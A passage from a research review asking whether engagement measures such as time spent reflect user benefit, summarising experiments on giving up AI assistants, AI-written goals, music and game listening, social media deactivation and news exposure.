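| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | Not on average, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Neither emotional state nor broader psychological wellbeing changed significantly. An effect of 0.10 SD is small. It would move a person of average loneliness from being less lonely than 50% of people to less lonely than about 54%. Zhao and colleagues planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so the estimate is quite uncertain.

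The most likely explanation is that people turned to each other for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or trying out ideas on colleagues. But only 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group explicitly mentioned this substitution. About as many of the answers reported little or no change in social life (42.3%) as reported an improvement (41.5%). An exploratory analysis linked more time socialising, and more satisfaction with it, a week into the experiment to lower loneliness at the end. The researchers did not randomise socialising, so this is only suggestive.

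The payment complicates the results. People in the two-week group received an $80 bonus if they complied, and people in the one-day group received $5.71. The extra $74 could pay for an evening out with friends. If the money had simply put people in a better mood, their emotional state would probably have improved too, but it didn't detectably improve. The larger bonus probably also helped keep people in the study. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but this works only if their data capture what made people drop out.

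The payment also affected who took part, because the study admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who rely on AI most would presumably have refused, and they might have lost much more without it.

Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI and is asked every day how many people they have met could easily guess what the researchers expect. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group (by 0.43 SD), but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared. Those records are noisy and cover only one product, so they don't show that people misreported their use. But the discrepancy makes it harder to know whether loneliness stayed lower because people kept using less AI, because they had formed new social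 habits, or because of how they answered the surveys.

The study also didn't measure how much work people got done. Participants may have worked the same hours and achieved less, so the lack of change in working time doesn't show that they lost nothing by giving up AI.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer showed a larger fall in loneliness, while daily minutes of AI use made no detectable difference. This comparison is weaker than the main result, since nobody randomised account age and early adopters may differ from other users. But it fits the explanation that AI replaces contact with people. A two-minute answer can replace a conversation with a colleague as completely as a twenty-minute one, so daily minutes could be a poor guide to this harm. For the same reason, a faster assistant might not reduce the harm, and could increase it if people then asked colleagues even less.

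### Is less time always better?

Even if extra time is often a drawback, a company that rewards an assistant for keeping conversations short risks rewarding wrong answers, because a confident wrong answer can end a conversation as quickly as a right one. Doing the work can also be part of the benefit to the user, as when a learner practises a skill that an assistant would otherwise take over.

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal goals. They asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves, and half received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection. The second group had to retype the AI's goals word for word, so both groups did a similar amount of typing. The AI spared the second group the work of deciding what to aim for and putting it into words.

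The AI wrote better goals by the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable. An AI judge gave them an average of 4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves, and human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90. But people felt less committed to the AI's goals (4.53 against 6.05 on a seven-point scale) and felt much less ownership of them (4.19 against 6.22). Two weeks later, 46.6% of the AI group said they had acted on at least two of their goals, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own.

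The figures on action are self-reported by the 332 people who returned for the second survey. People may also find it easier to count something as a step towards a vague goal than towards a precise one, which would favour the goals they wrote themselves. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the gap in commitment appeared before anyone had acted. The sense of ownership people reported at the start also predicted whether they acted later, and accounted for about a third of the AI's effect on action.

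The experiment shows how an assistant could produce a better document with less work from the user and still leave that user worse off. Measuring time saved, or task success based on the quality of the goals, would miss this loss. Ownership also fell about 55% more among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among confident people, and the less confident group may be the most likely to ask for this kind of help. The experiment did not vary the length of conversations, so it doesn't directly show that longer ones would have helped.

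AI help with goals doesn't necessarily reduce motivation. The chatbot in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* helped people make progress, though Chi and colleagues note that it helped no more than a written questionnaire that prompted similar reflection. They suggest that an assistant should ask for the user's own draft and then propose revisions. That would take more of the user's time than receiving finished goals, and their experiment did not test whether it would preserve the motivation to act.

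## Does more time with music or games mean a happier user?

Engagement measures seem well suited to music and games, because people mostly benefit while they are listening or playing and can judge for themselves whether they are enjoying it. But there are two separate questions: whether listening data show how satisfied someone is with a service's recommendations, and whether spending more time listening or playing makes people feel better over days or weeks. A service's data could predict satisfaction very well without showing whether its users are happier.

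### The same scroll can be good or bad

A minute of scrolling through Spotify's home page probably annoys someone who wants a particular song, but someone looking for new music may enjoy it. A search engine can use the query to tell these people apart, but people reach a home page without typing anything.

In *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021) describe a 2019 study they ran at Spotify with three colleagues. The team used interviews, an in-app survey and a statistical grouping of the answers to identify eight intents, such as getting to saved music quickly, discovering something to listen to now, finding background music and exploring an artist in depth. They then collected 200,000 judgements about intent and satisfaction from 116,000 users, and tried to predict satisfaction from what people had done in the app.

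A model that treated all sessions alike did barely better than chance, even with the user's intent among its inputs. Separate models for each intent did much better. The best results mostly came from a model that combined the two approaches. It treated intents as different variations on a shared pattern, so it could use what it had learned about common intents to help with rare ones. It was over 20% more accurate than the first model.

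Some invented numbers show how a single model can fail. Suppose that there are 100 sessions for each combination of intent and scrolling:

| User's intent | Satisfied after little scrolling | Satisfied after a lot of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Hear a particular song now | 80% | 40% |
| Browse | 40% | 80% |
| Both together | 60% | 60% |

Scrolling is a strong predictor of satisfaction within each group but useless in the combined data. Adding the user's group to the model doesn't help if it only shifts the prediction by a fixed amount, because the two groups are equally satisfied on average. The model has to let more scrolling raise predicted satisfaction for one group and lower it for the other.

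Other signals also mattered only for some intents. How quickly people found something to play was among the most informative signals when they wanted their saved music, but uninformative when they wanted something in the background. When people were exploring an artist, saving or downloading tracks mattered more.

The result held up only partly on a video service. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, repeated the study with 2,632 survey responses from users of Videoland, a Dutch streaming service. Knowing users' intent helped predict which of them were dissatisfied, but made no clear difference to predicting which were satisfied. The much smaller sample may be part of the reason. Spotify users also explored by playing songs, while Videoland users explored by browsing the site and watching trailers, so playing time would capture exploration only on Spotify.

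Both studies depend on the few people who answered surveys, 4.5% of those asked at Spotify and 3% at Videoland. Videoland's survey may also have changed what people did. It listed adding something to a watchlist as a possible intent, and people who got as far as that question bookmarked three times as many items as the average user. Bénédict and colleagues suspect some of them had only just discovered the watchlist button.

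In ordinary use, people don't tell the service what they want, so it has to infer this. *IntentRec* (2024) describes a Netflix recommender that predicts the intent of a session, then uses that prediction to help predict the next item. Listening and viewing data can therefore indicate something about satisfaction, but mainly when combined with some idea of what the user came for, which a count of minutes doesn't include.

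### Variety and coming back

A recommender that satisfies people today might still narrow what they listen to, and so give them less reason to stay. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on over 100 million users in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020). They mapped songs so that those often found on the same playlists were close together, then measured how widely each person's listening was spread across the map.

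Among people who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to have left a year later. Users of the free service were up to 35 points more likely to start paying if they listened widely. Among the heaviest listeners, whether people stayed was more closely related to variety than to the number of songs they played. But algorithms chose less varied songs than people chose for themselves, and users whose listening became more varied over the year tended to move away from the algorithms.

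So recommendations might increase plays now but reduce retention later. However, these findings are only associations. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a keen music lover may both listen widely and keep a subscription, in which case pushing other users towards variety might not keep them subscribed.

An experiment on podcasts gives better evidence of what recommendations do. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed two weeks of data on 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast there. Everyone saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, an algorithm chose them to suit each user's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

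Personalised suggestions raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower on average with personalised suggestions, but variety across the whole group was 6.0% higher because people's selections differed more from one another.

Holtz and colleagues caution that the 11.5% fall is not a causal estimate, because the suggestions also changed who listened. The extra streams came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, and they streamed only about 1.5 each. Someone who has streamed a single podcast usually gets the lowest possible variety score, so adding many such people lowers the average even if nobody's listening has become narrower. It's also unclear how much variety matters to the user. Finding one podcast you love could easily be better than sampling six, even though it would result in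 a lower variety score.

In 2025 Spotify was still optimising part of its home page for a short-term measure. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, deployed that March, that sets each user's mix of music and podcasts. During training, the system got a reward of 1 if the user streamed anything from the page and 0 if they didn't. In an A/B test against a system based on the user's previous 90 days of listening, it raised total minutes streamed by 1.28% and the share of users who started a stream from the home page by 1.54%.

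This reward has some merit, since a home page is clearly failing if nobody plays anything from it. But the reward is the same whether someone found the perfect album at once or settled for a mediocre one after a long search. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on short-term engagement, and they leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

### Does more listening improve people's mood?

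A song can be well chosen without making the listener happier a week later. Wesseldijk, Ullén and Mosing (2026) studied everyday music listening and mental health in Swedish twins, using data on about 10,500 people from 2012 and 9,500 from 2022. They found no evidence that people who listened more had better or worse mental health, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in *Is There a Link Between Listening to Music and Mental Health?* (2026).

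The researchers found that people with depression, anxiety or loneliness were more likely to use music to regulate their mood. This kind of listening may make people worse, or distressed people may turn to music for relief. Comparing identical twins helps to test both explanations, because they share their genes and usually their upbringing. When twins differed in this habit, the one who used music to regulate mood was no more likely to have mental health problems than the other. It therefore seems more likely that something the twins share makes some people prone to both distress and this way of listening. Mosing notes that structured music therapy can improve mental health, but this is no reason to expect the same from listening to more music.

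The twin study compares different people, but Johannes, Dienlin and colleagues followed the same people from week to week in *No effect of different types of media on well-being* (2022). They analysed six weekly surveys from the UK's first lockdown, in April and May 2020, in which 2,159 people reported how they felt and how much time they had spent on music, television, films, video games, books, magazines and audiobooks.

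People who listened to music felt slightly worse than people who didn't, but the same person felt slightly better at the end of a week with music than at the end of one without. Television showed the same pattern. Going from no television to some was associated with a rise in affect of about a third of a point on an eleven-point scale.

Extra time made almost no difference. An extra hour of television a day was associated with affect a few hundredths of a point lower, which could easily be chance. An extra hour of music was associated with slightly better affect, but the data were also compatible with no effect or a slight decline. The other five media had no clear within-person effects on affect, and none of the seven had a clear effect on life satisfaction.

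If using a medium at all matters more than how long people use it, then a service has a modest reason to judge benefit by whether someone came back this week rather than by how many minutes they stayed. But when someone has an unusual week without music, that week may be bad for other reasons.

The figures for time are also poor. Participants' reported media use added up to almost half of each day on average, which is very likely an overestimate, and such errors tend to hide real effects. The surveys did not cover what people watched or listened to, or why. Johannes and colleagues accept that particular content and motives could have meaningful effects in both directions.

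### Hours of play

Games companies log exactly when people play, so researchers don't have to rely on players' memories. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski used these logs for two games in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021) and found a small positive relation between play time and affect. But they only compared different people with one another.

In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed players over six weeks. Seven companies supplied the logs of 38,935 people, each of whom played one of seven games, including *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and *Gran Turismo Sport*. Playing an hour a day more than usual predicted a 0.03-point rise in affect over the next two weeks, on a 13-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16. It also predicted a 0.04-point fall in life satisfaction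 on an 11-point scale, with a range that also included zero. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that the average player would need to play about ten extra hours a day to notice a difference in how they felt.

People's reasons for playing predicted their wellbeing better than their hours did. When players felt more than usual that they were playing because they wanted to, they later reported slightly higher affect and life satisfaction. When they felt more pressure to play, both were slightly lower, though this was less certain. A one-point rise in wanting to play, on a seven-point scale, predicted a 0.10-point rise in affect, which is less than the 0.26 points that Vuorre and colleagues gave as the smallest noticeable change.

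The main weakness is that only 0.1% to 3% of invited players, depending on the game, answered the first survey, and many of them dropped out later. The researchers tested how different assumptions about the missing answers would change the result. More play appeared beneficial if they assumed that the dropouts felt worse than the model predicted, and harmful if they assumed that the dropouts felt better. The estimate of roughly zero therefore depends on the dropouts having felt about as the model predicted.

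Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, found a similar pattern among 703 American adults, using logs of their time on Nintendo's own Switch games. Hours played did not predict wellbeing over any period tested, from the past hour to the past year. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful relation, partly because over half of the participants had not played any of the logged games in the previous two weeks.

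Players who thought gaming supported the rest of their lives, such as their work and friendships, reported better wellbeing, however much they played. Asking users how a product fits into their lives might therefore be more informative than counting their hours. But the questionnaire was new and unvalidated, and people who already feel bad may judge their hobbies more negatively.

### A lottery for consoles

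The most favourable evidence for games comes from Japan, where shops ran short of consoles during the pandemic and held lotteries to decide who could buy one. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, compared lottery winners and losers using 8,192 survey responses. Winning the chance to buy a console reduced psychological distress by about 0.2 SD for the Nintendo Switch and about 0.1 SD for the PlayStation 5. The PlayStation winners were also more satisfied with their lives, by 0.15 to 0.18 SD.

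An ordinary analysis of the same surveys, without the lotteries, tended to link gaming with slightly more distress. The lottery results suggest this link is misleading, perhaps because people with frustrating or lonely lives play more.

Egami and colleagues also estimated what an extra hour of play is worth. Winners played about half an hour a day more than losers. If playing longer were the only way in which winning affected people, dividing the effect on life satisfaction by the increase in play would give the effect of each daily hour:

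0.15 SD ÷ 0.53 hours ≈ 0.28 SD per hour

Their full calculation gives 0.27 SD for life satisfaction (range 0.06 to 0.47) and 0.20 SD for mental health (range 0.01 to 0.40). The ranges are wide, but these estimates are much more positive than the findings from the game logs.

The assumption behind the division is doubtful, though. Winners may have enjoyed their usual hours more because the new console had better games, or because they could now play with their families. They may also have been pleased to get something so hard to buy, while the losers were disappointed. Egami and colleagues put more trust in their estimates for owning a console, which don't attribute the whole effect to hours. Owning a Switch improved mental health by 0.60 SD, and owning a PlayStation 5 by 0.12 SD. They also found that play beyond three hours a day brought less benefit.

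These effects could be smaller in normal times. During the pandemic, people were more distressed and had fewer other things to do, so an hour of gaming was less likely to replace exercise or an evening with friends. In comments for the Science Media Centre, Josh McGiff of the University of Limerick adds that the study did not record which kinds of games people played or whether they played with others. Playing with others may have provided much of the benefit while people were keeping their distance.

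The lottery measured the effect of access to a new console, while the game logs measured what happened when people who already had a game played it for longer, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both fit the British finding that using a medium at all matters more than how long people use it.

### Weak, but mostly harmless

Time spent on music or games seems to be a weak guide to wellbeing, and spending more of it seems mostly harmless. A rise in minutes is therefore hardly evidence that a new feature has made users happier. But a company that optimises for minutes is also less likely to do serious damage here than in a domain where extra use makes people worse off.

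"Mostly harmless" is partly an inference, because none of these wellbeing studies tested a design change that made people listen or play longer. They measured hours that people spent for their own reasons. A daily login bonus may produce hours that feel more like an obligation, and the game logs are some evidence that such hours are worse. An average close to zero could also hide some players who benefit a great deal and others who lose control of their playing.

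However, these studies may undervalue engagement, because most of their questions were about how people had felt over the previous day, fortnight or month. An enjoyable evening is a benefit even if the person feels no better a week later. Ballou and colleagues found that wellbeing was more closely related to play in the last hour or two than to play over longer periods, but only 30 of their participants had played shortly before the survey. If that pattern is real, minutes played could be a reasonable measure of how much people enjoy a game while they play it, even though they barely predict how those people will feel the next week.

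## Does time on social feeds make people better off?

The best evidence on games came from lotteries that gave some people access to a console. For social feeds, researchers have done the reverse and paid randomly chosen users to stop using them.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of these people and paid them $102 to deactivate for the four weeks, while the rest deactivated for only a day.

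An index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD among those who left. Life satisfaction improved by 0.12 SD, anxiety by 0.10, depression by 0.09 and happiness by 0.08. The researchers also texted people to ask how they felt at that moment. Those answers improved slightly too, but the change could have been due to chance.

Heavier Facebook users had lower wellbeing before the experiment. Treating that correlation as cause and effect would have greatly exaggerated the harm, predicting a gain of about 0.23 standard deviations from leaving Facebook. Lonely or depressed people may simply spend more time on it.

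*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users with help from Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to leave for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for only the first week. The results therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away on an index of how often people felt happy, depressed or anxious.

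| Experiment | People who completed it | Time away | Less time on the platform per day | Where the time went | Improvement in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 60 minutes | Mostly offline, by people's own account | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 5 extra weeks | 37 minutes | About three-quarters to other apps | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 5 extra weeks | 20 minutes | All to other apps | 0.041 |

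These effects are small. Leaving Facebook in 2020 would have moved an average user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

The phone records show that people who left Instagram spent no more time offline on average, so any gain came from replacing Instagram with other apps. Giving up all feeds could have quite different effects.

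Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the 2020 experiments, and only people willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week could take part. The sample therefore excludes the most attached users, and it's unclear whether they would gain more or less from leaving than the participants did.

Neither study clearly showed that heavy users benefited more than light users from cutting back, a difference we would expect if every minute on a feed did the same harm. Time spent may therefore be a poor guide to harm as well as to benefit, although the 2018 study relied on people's own estimates of their use.

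### The price of leaving

The median user in the 2018 experiment wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the mean was $180. Those amounts are higher than we would expect if leaving makes people slightly happier. Multiplied by 172 million American users, the mean comes to about $31 billion for four weeks. By this measure, Facebook's benefits to its users are very large.

Four weeks off Facebook did little to change how much people valued it. About 80% of those who left said the break had been good for them, but the payment they wanted for staying off another four weeks fell by at most 14%.

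Part of the explanation may be that surveys of mood and life satisfaction miss some of what people value. One participant whom Allcott and colleagues interviewed spent a lot of time alone and felt cut off from people they liked. Others missed posting about family birthdays or taking part in online groups. Someone could reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for these things. The prices may also be unreliable, since people have little practice valuing a service they get for free.

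Two further explanations are that people have trouble stopping, and that each person stays because everyone else does. Both have experiments behind them.

### Trouble stopping

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the next three weeks, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

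Separately, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits on their own apps. Most people in this group couldn't immediately override their limits. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the study. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without them.

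The researchers then built a model to estimate how long people would spend on the apps if they had no self-control problems. They treated the 22 minutes as the immediate effect of removing those problems. But using an app today also makes people want to use it more tomorrow, so they estimated that the long-run effect is larger, at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

That figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and on the assumption that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true share would be higher. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and an app that only offered limits would probably have had less effect.

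Even if a third of use is excessive, the apps may still be worth having. In a later summary, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. They estimate that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users. So self-control problems can explain many unwanted minutes but not much of the payment users would require to leave. That payment also fell only modestly after four weeks away, when the habit should have weakened.

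Using the apps less improved wellbeing modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations for people who received payments and 0.04 for those with limits, though the second gain could be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

The main difficulty for a company choosing what to optimise is that both enjoyable and addictive features increase time spent. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing them by how much time people want their future selves to spend on the feature. People want to allow themselves more time if a feature is simply entertaining, but want to restrict their time if it worsens their self-control. Only the simply entertaining feature improves wellbeing.

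Courts now face this distinction too. Allcott and colleagues note that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. *K.G.M. v. Meta* was the first of thousands of pending social media addiction suits to reach trial. One verdict is weak evidence about the average user, but it gives companies a financial reason to find out which kind of feature they have built.

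### Staying because others do

People with perfect self-control could still be worse off because a platform exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, to deactivate their accounts for four weeks under different conditions. Each student might have to act on their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

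| What happens | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers also ask the other participating students to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A comparison with a world without TikTok shows how this can be consistent. If that world has a value of zero, the average student who uses TikTok is at −$24 in a world with it. Quitting while others stay would make that student another $55 worse off, at −$79, so the student keeps using TikTok while wishing that nobody did. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for quitting while others stay.

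In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. When asked why they stayed, these users most often cited fear of missing out. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, where missing out should matter much less. Students placed a large positive value on those, so the negative values for social media probably don't come from a general dislike of technology companies or a quirk of the questions.

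The exact figures are less reliable. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% had been willing to pay for a joint deactivation. For Instagram, more users said this when asked directly (57%) than were willing to pay. Only about half of those who started the surveys joined the deactivation study, and college students may fear missing out more than older people do. The researchers measured what students would pay for a shared break, which doesn't show how they would feel during one.

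The trap is a serious problem for engagement measures because it affects return visits as well as minutes. Someone who opens Instagram every day to avoid being left out will score very high on retention. Bing's users could switch to another search engine without losing touch with anyone, so their return was better evidence that they had found Bing useful.

A company can also increase use of a product by making things worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. This may sell more iPhones without improving them, because people want to avoid the stigma of the green bubble.

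A personal time limit can help with self-control, but it can't free someone from a collective trap if their friends stay on the platform. For the same reason, the deactivation experiments may not show what would happen if a whole social circle left at once.

### Hiding toxic posts

Leaving a platform changes many things at once. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one kind of content in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They asked 742 people to install a browser extension that, for a random group, hid rude, disrespectful or hostile posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. This removed about 7% of what that group would have seen.

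People's own posts on Facebook and Twitter became less toxic, but a combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook in the browser fell by about 9%, the number of ads people saw there fell by 27%, and people spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit. A platform that adopted the change would therefore lose some business to its competitors, and the change would look like a failure in its A/B tests.

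This doesn't show that users were worse off. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. They seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. Profanity made no significant difference to the payment they wanted, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. The researchers could not have told from clicks on the comments which post people enjoyed and which they disliked.

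In a later experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic content from some of them for six weeks. Surprisingly, those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect.

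The harm most likely came from loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. A hostile post may come from a friend or show what people in the user's own political camp are arguing about, so hiding it removes some of the feeling of being among others. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics more than personal ties.

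Together, the two field experiments slightly favour engagement as a measure. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in one and worsened mental health in the other, so a feed that maximised engagement would have kept posts that seem to have helped users on balance. But the experiments involved different people and partly different platforms. The harm in the second is also larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook altogether, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a feed around it. Effects on people other than the users matter too, because hate speech online can contribute to violence against the people it targets.

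### Small averages and large differences

Gains of 0.04 to 0.09 SD could be evidence that feeds matter little to most people's wellbeing. Panel studies, which follow the same people over time, often seem to support this view. Within-person effects were close to zero in the British media surveys and the game logs, and small among the adolescents Pouwels and colleagues studied.

However, Allcott and colleagues checked this kind of analysis against their 2020 experiments and found that comparing different people and comparing the same person over time both gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. A near-zero result from a panel study is therefore only weak evidence that a feed is harmless. The same caution should apply to the reassuring results for games.

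Some users may also be affected more than the small averages suggest. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.11 SD, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and could be due to chance. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, which makes them less reliable than the main results. Self-control problems also vary widely. In the time-limit experiment, they accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of people, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

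The 2018 experiment found little evidence for the common hypothesis that feeds are better for people who comment and talk to friends than for those who only scroll. A company therefore can't assume that optimizing for comments is healthier for users than optimizing for time spent, especially since toxic posts draw people into the comments.

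## Does engaging with news leave people better informed and better off?

News can help or harm people in at least three ways. It can affect what they know about current events, their mood, and how they treat other citizens, for example through what they share and how they regard people who vote differently. A reader can gain in one way and lose in another, so a company that wants engagement to reflect the benefit of news first has to decide which benefit it means.

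### Changing how much news people see

Three large experiments changed how much news people saw on social media. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and turn on notifications. A randomly chosen group followed news accounts, and the rest followed accounts on subjects such as cooking, cinema or art.

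In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues offered a random half of 2,246 French Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts during the 2022 presidential election.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five new ways of ranking posts in a study of 9,386 people, including a control group. One version, which 1,444 people received, added posts from 95 credible news sources until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

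All three teams measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other.

| Change | News knowledge | Mood or experience | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following news accounts (Altay and colleagues) | +0.07 SD | Not measured | No significant change |
| Leaving Facebook (Arceneaux and colleagues) | −0.07 SD | Wellbeing +0.05 SD | No significant change |
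| Adding news to feeds (Stray and colleagues) | No significant change | Experience of the platforms −0.07 SD | −0.04 SD |

These effects are all small. Following news accounts led to about one extra correct answer for every eight people on a seven-question quiz. But an improvement in one of the three benefits clearly doesn't always come with an improvement in the others. People who left Facebook felt slightly better but knew slightly less, while people who got extra news in their feeds became slightly less polarised but enjoyed the platforms slightly less.

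In both of the first two experiments, social media seems to have informed people more than it misinformed them. People who followed the news became better at recognising true stories but no better at rejecting false ones. Those who left Facebook became worse at recognising true political headlines but no more or less likely to believe false ones.

Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that Facebook brings news to people who would not look for it. People who left Facebook spent less time following political news overall, so they didn't make up the loss elsewhere. Their knowledge of sport and entertainment did not change. The researchers sent half of those who left messages with advice, including tips on finding accurate information, but any gain in knowledge had disappeared by the end of the study. Combining their results with those of earlier deactivation experiments, they estimate that leaving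 Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations and raises wellbeing by 0.05.

This is some of the best evidence in favour of engagement as a measure for news, since using Facebook seems to leave people knowing more about politics. However, it concerns access to Facebook, not design changes that keep people there longer.

The people who followed news accounts also didn't feel better informed, even though they were. A company that asked its users whether they had learned anything would therefore have missed the gain, and one that measured time spent might have missed it too. The gains were clearest among people who turned on notifications, and those who followed the accounts without them showed no significant gain. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose whether to turn notifications on. But if it holds, much of the learning may have come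 from headlines that people read in a few seconds without opening the app.

It's less clear why adding news to feeds didn't raise knowledge. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most participants didn't answer the final survey, so Stray and colleagues could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in France and Germany.

### Is news bad for people's mood?

People who leave Facebook give up family photos and arguments with strangers as well as news, so the French experiment can't show how news itself affects mood. In the experiment that added news, people reported worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant or because the posts came from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing across the five versions combined.

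*The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looked at news more directly, though without an experiment. The researchers compared more than 80,000 people who had engaged with the news feed on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, with a similar number who never had. They matched the two groups on their earlier activity and language, then used software to look for signs of distress in what people wrote afterwards.

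The news group scored 51% higher for language typical of depression, 36% higher for anxiety and 28% higher for stress. But they scored 41% lower for loneliness, and they posted roughly two comments a day, compared with 0.28 in the other group. Pal and colleagues conclude that everyday news strains people emotionally but also connects them with others.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, matching can't remove the effect of something that changed at the same time. Someone who becomes worried about politics may start both reading the news feed and writing anxious posts. Second, the researchers inferred people's feelings from their words, using software trained on Reddit's mental health forums. A person discussing a war will use grim language even if they aren't depressed, and someone who argues with strangers all day may be lonely without sounding lonely.

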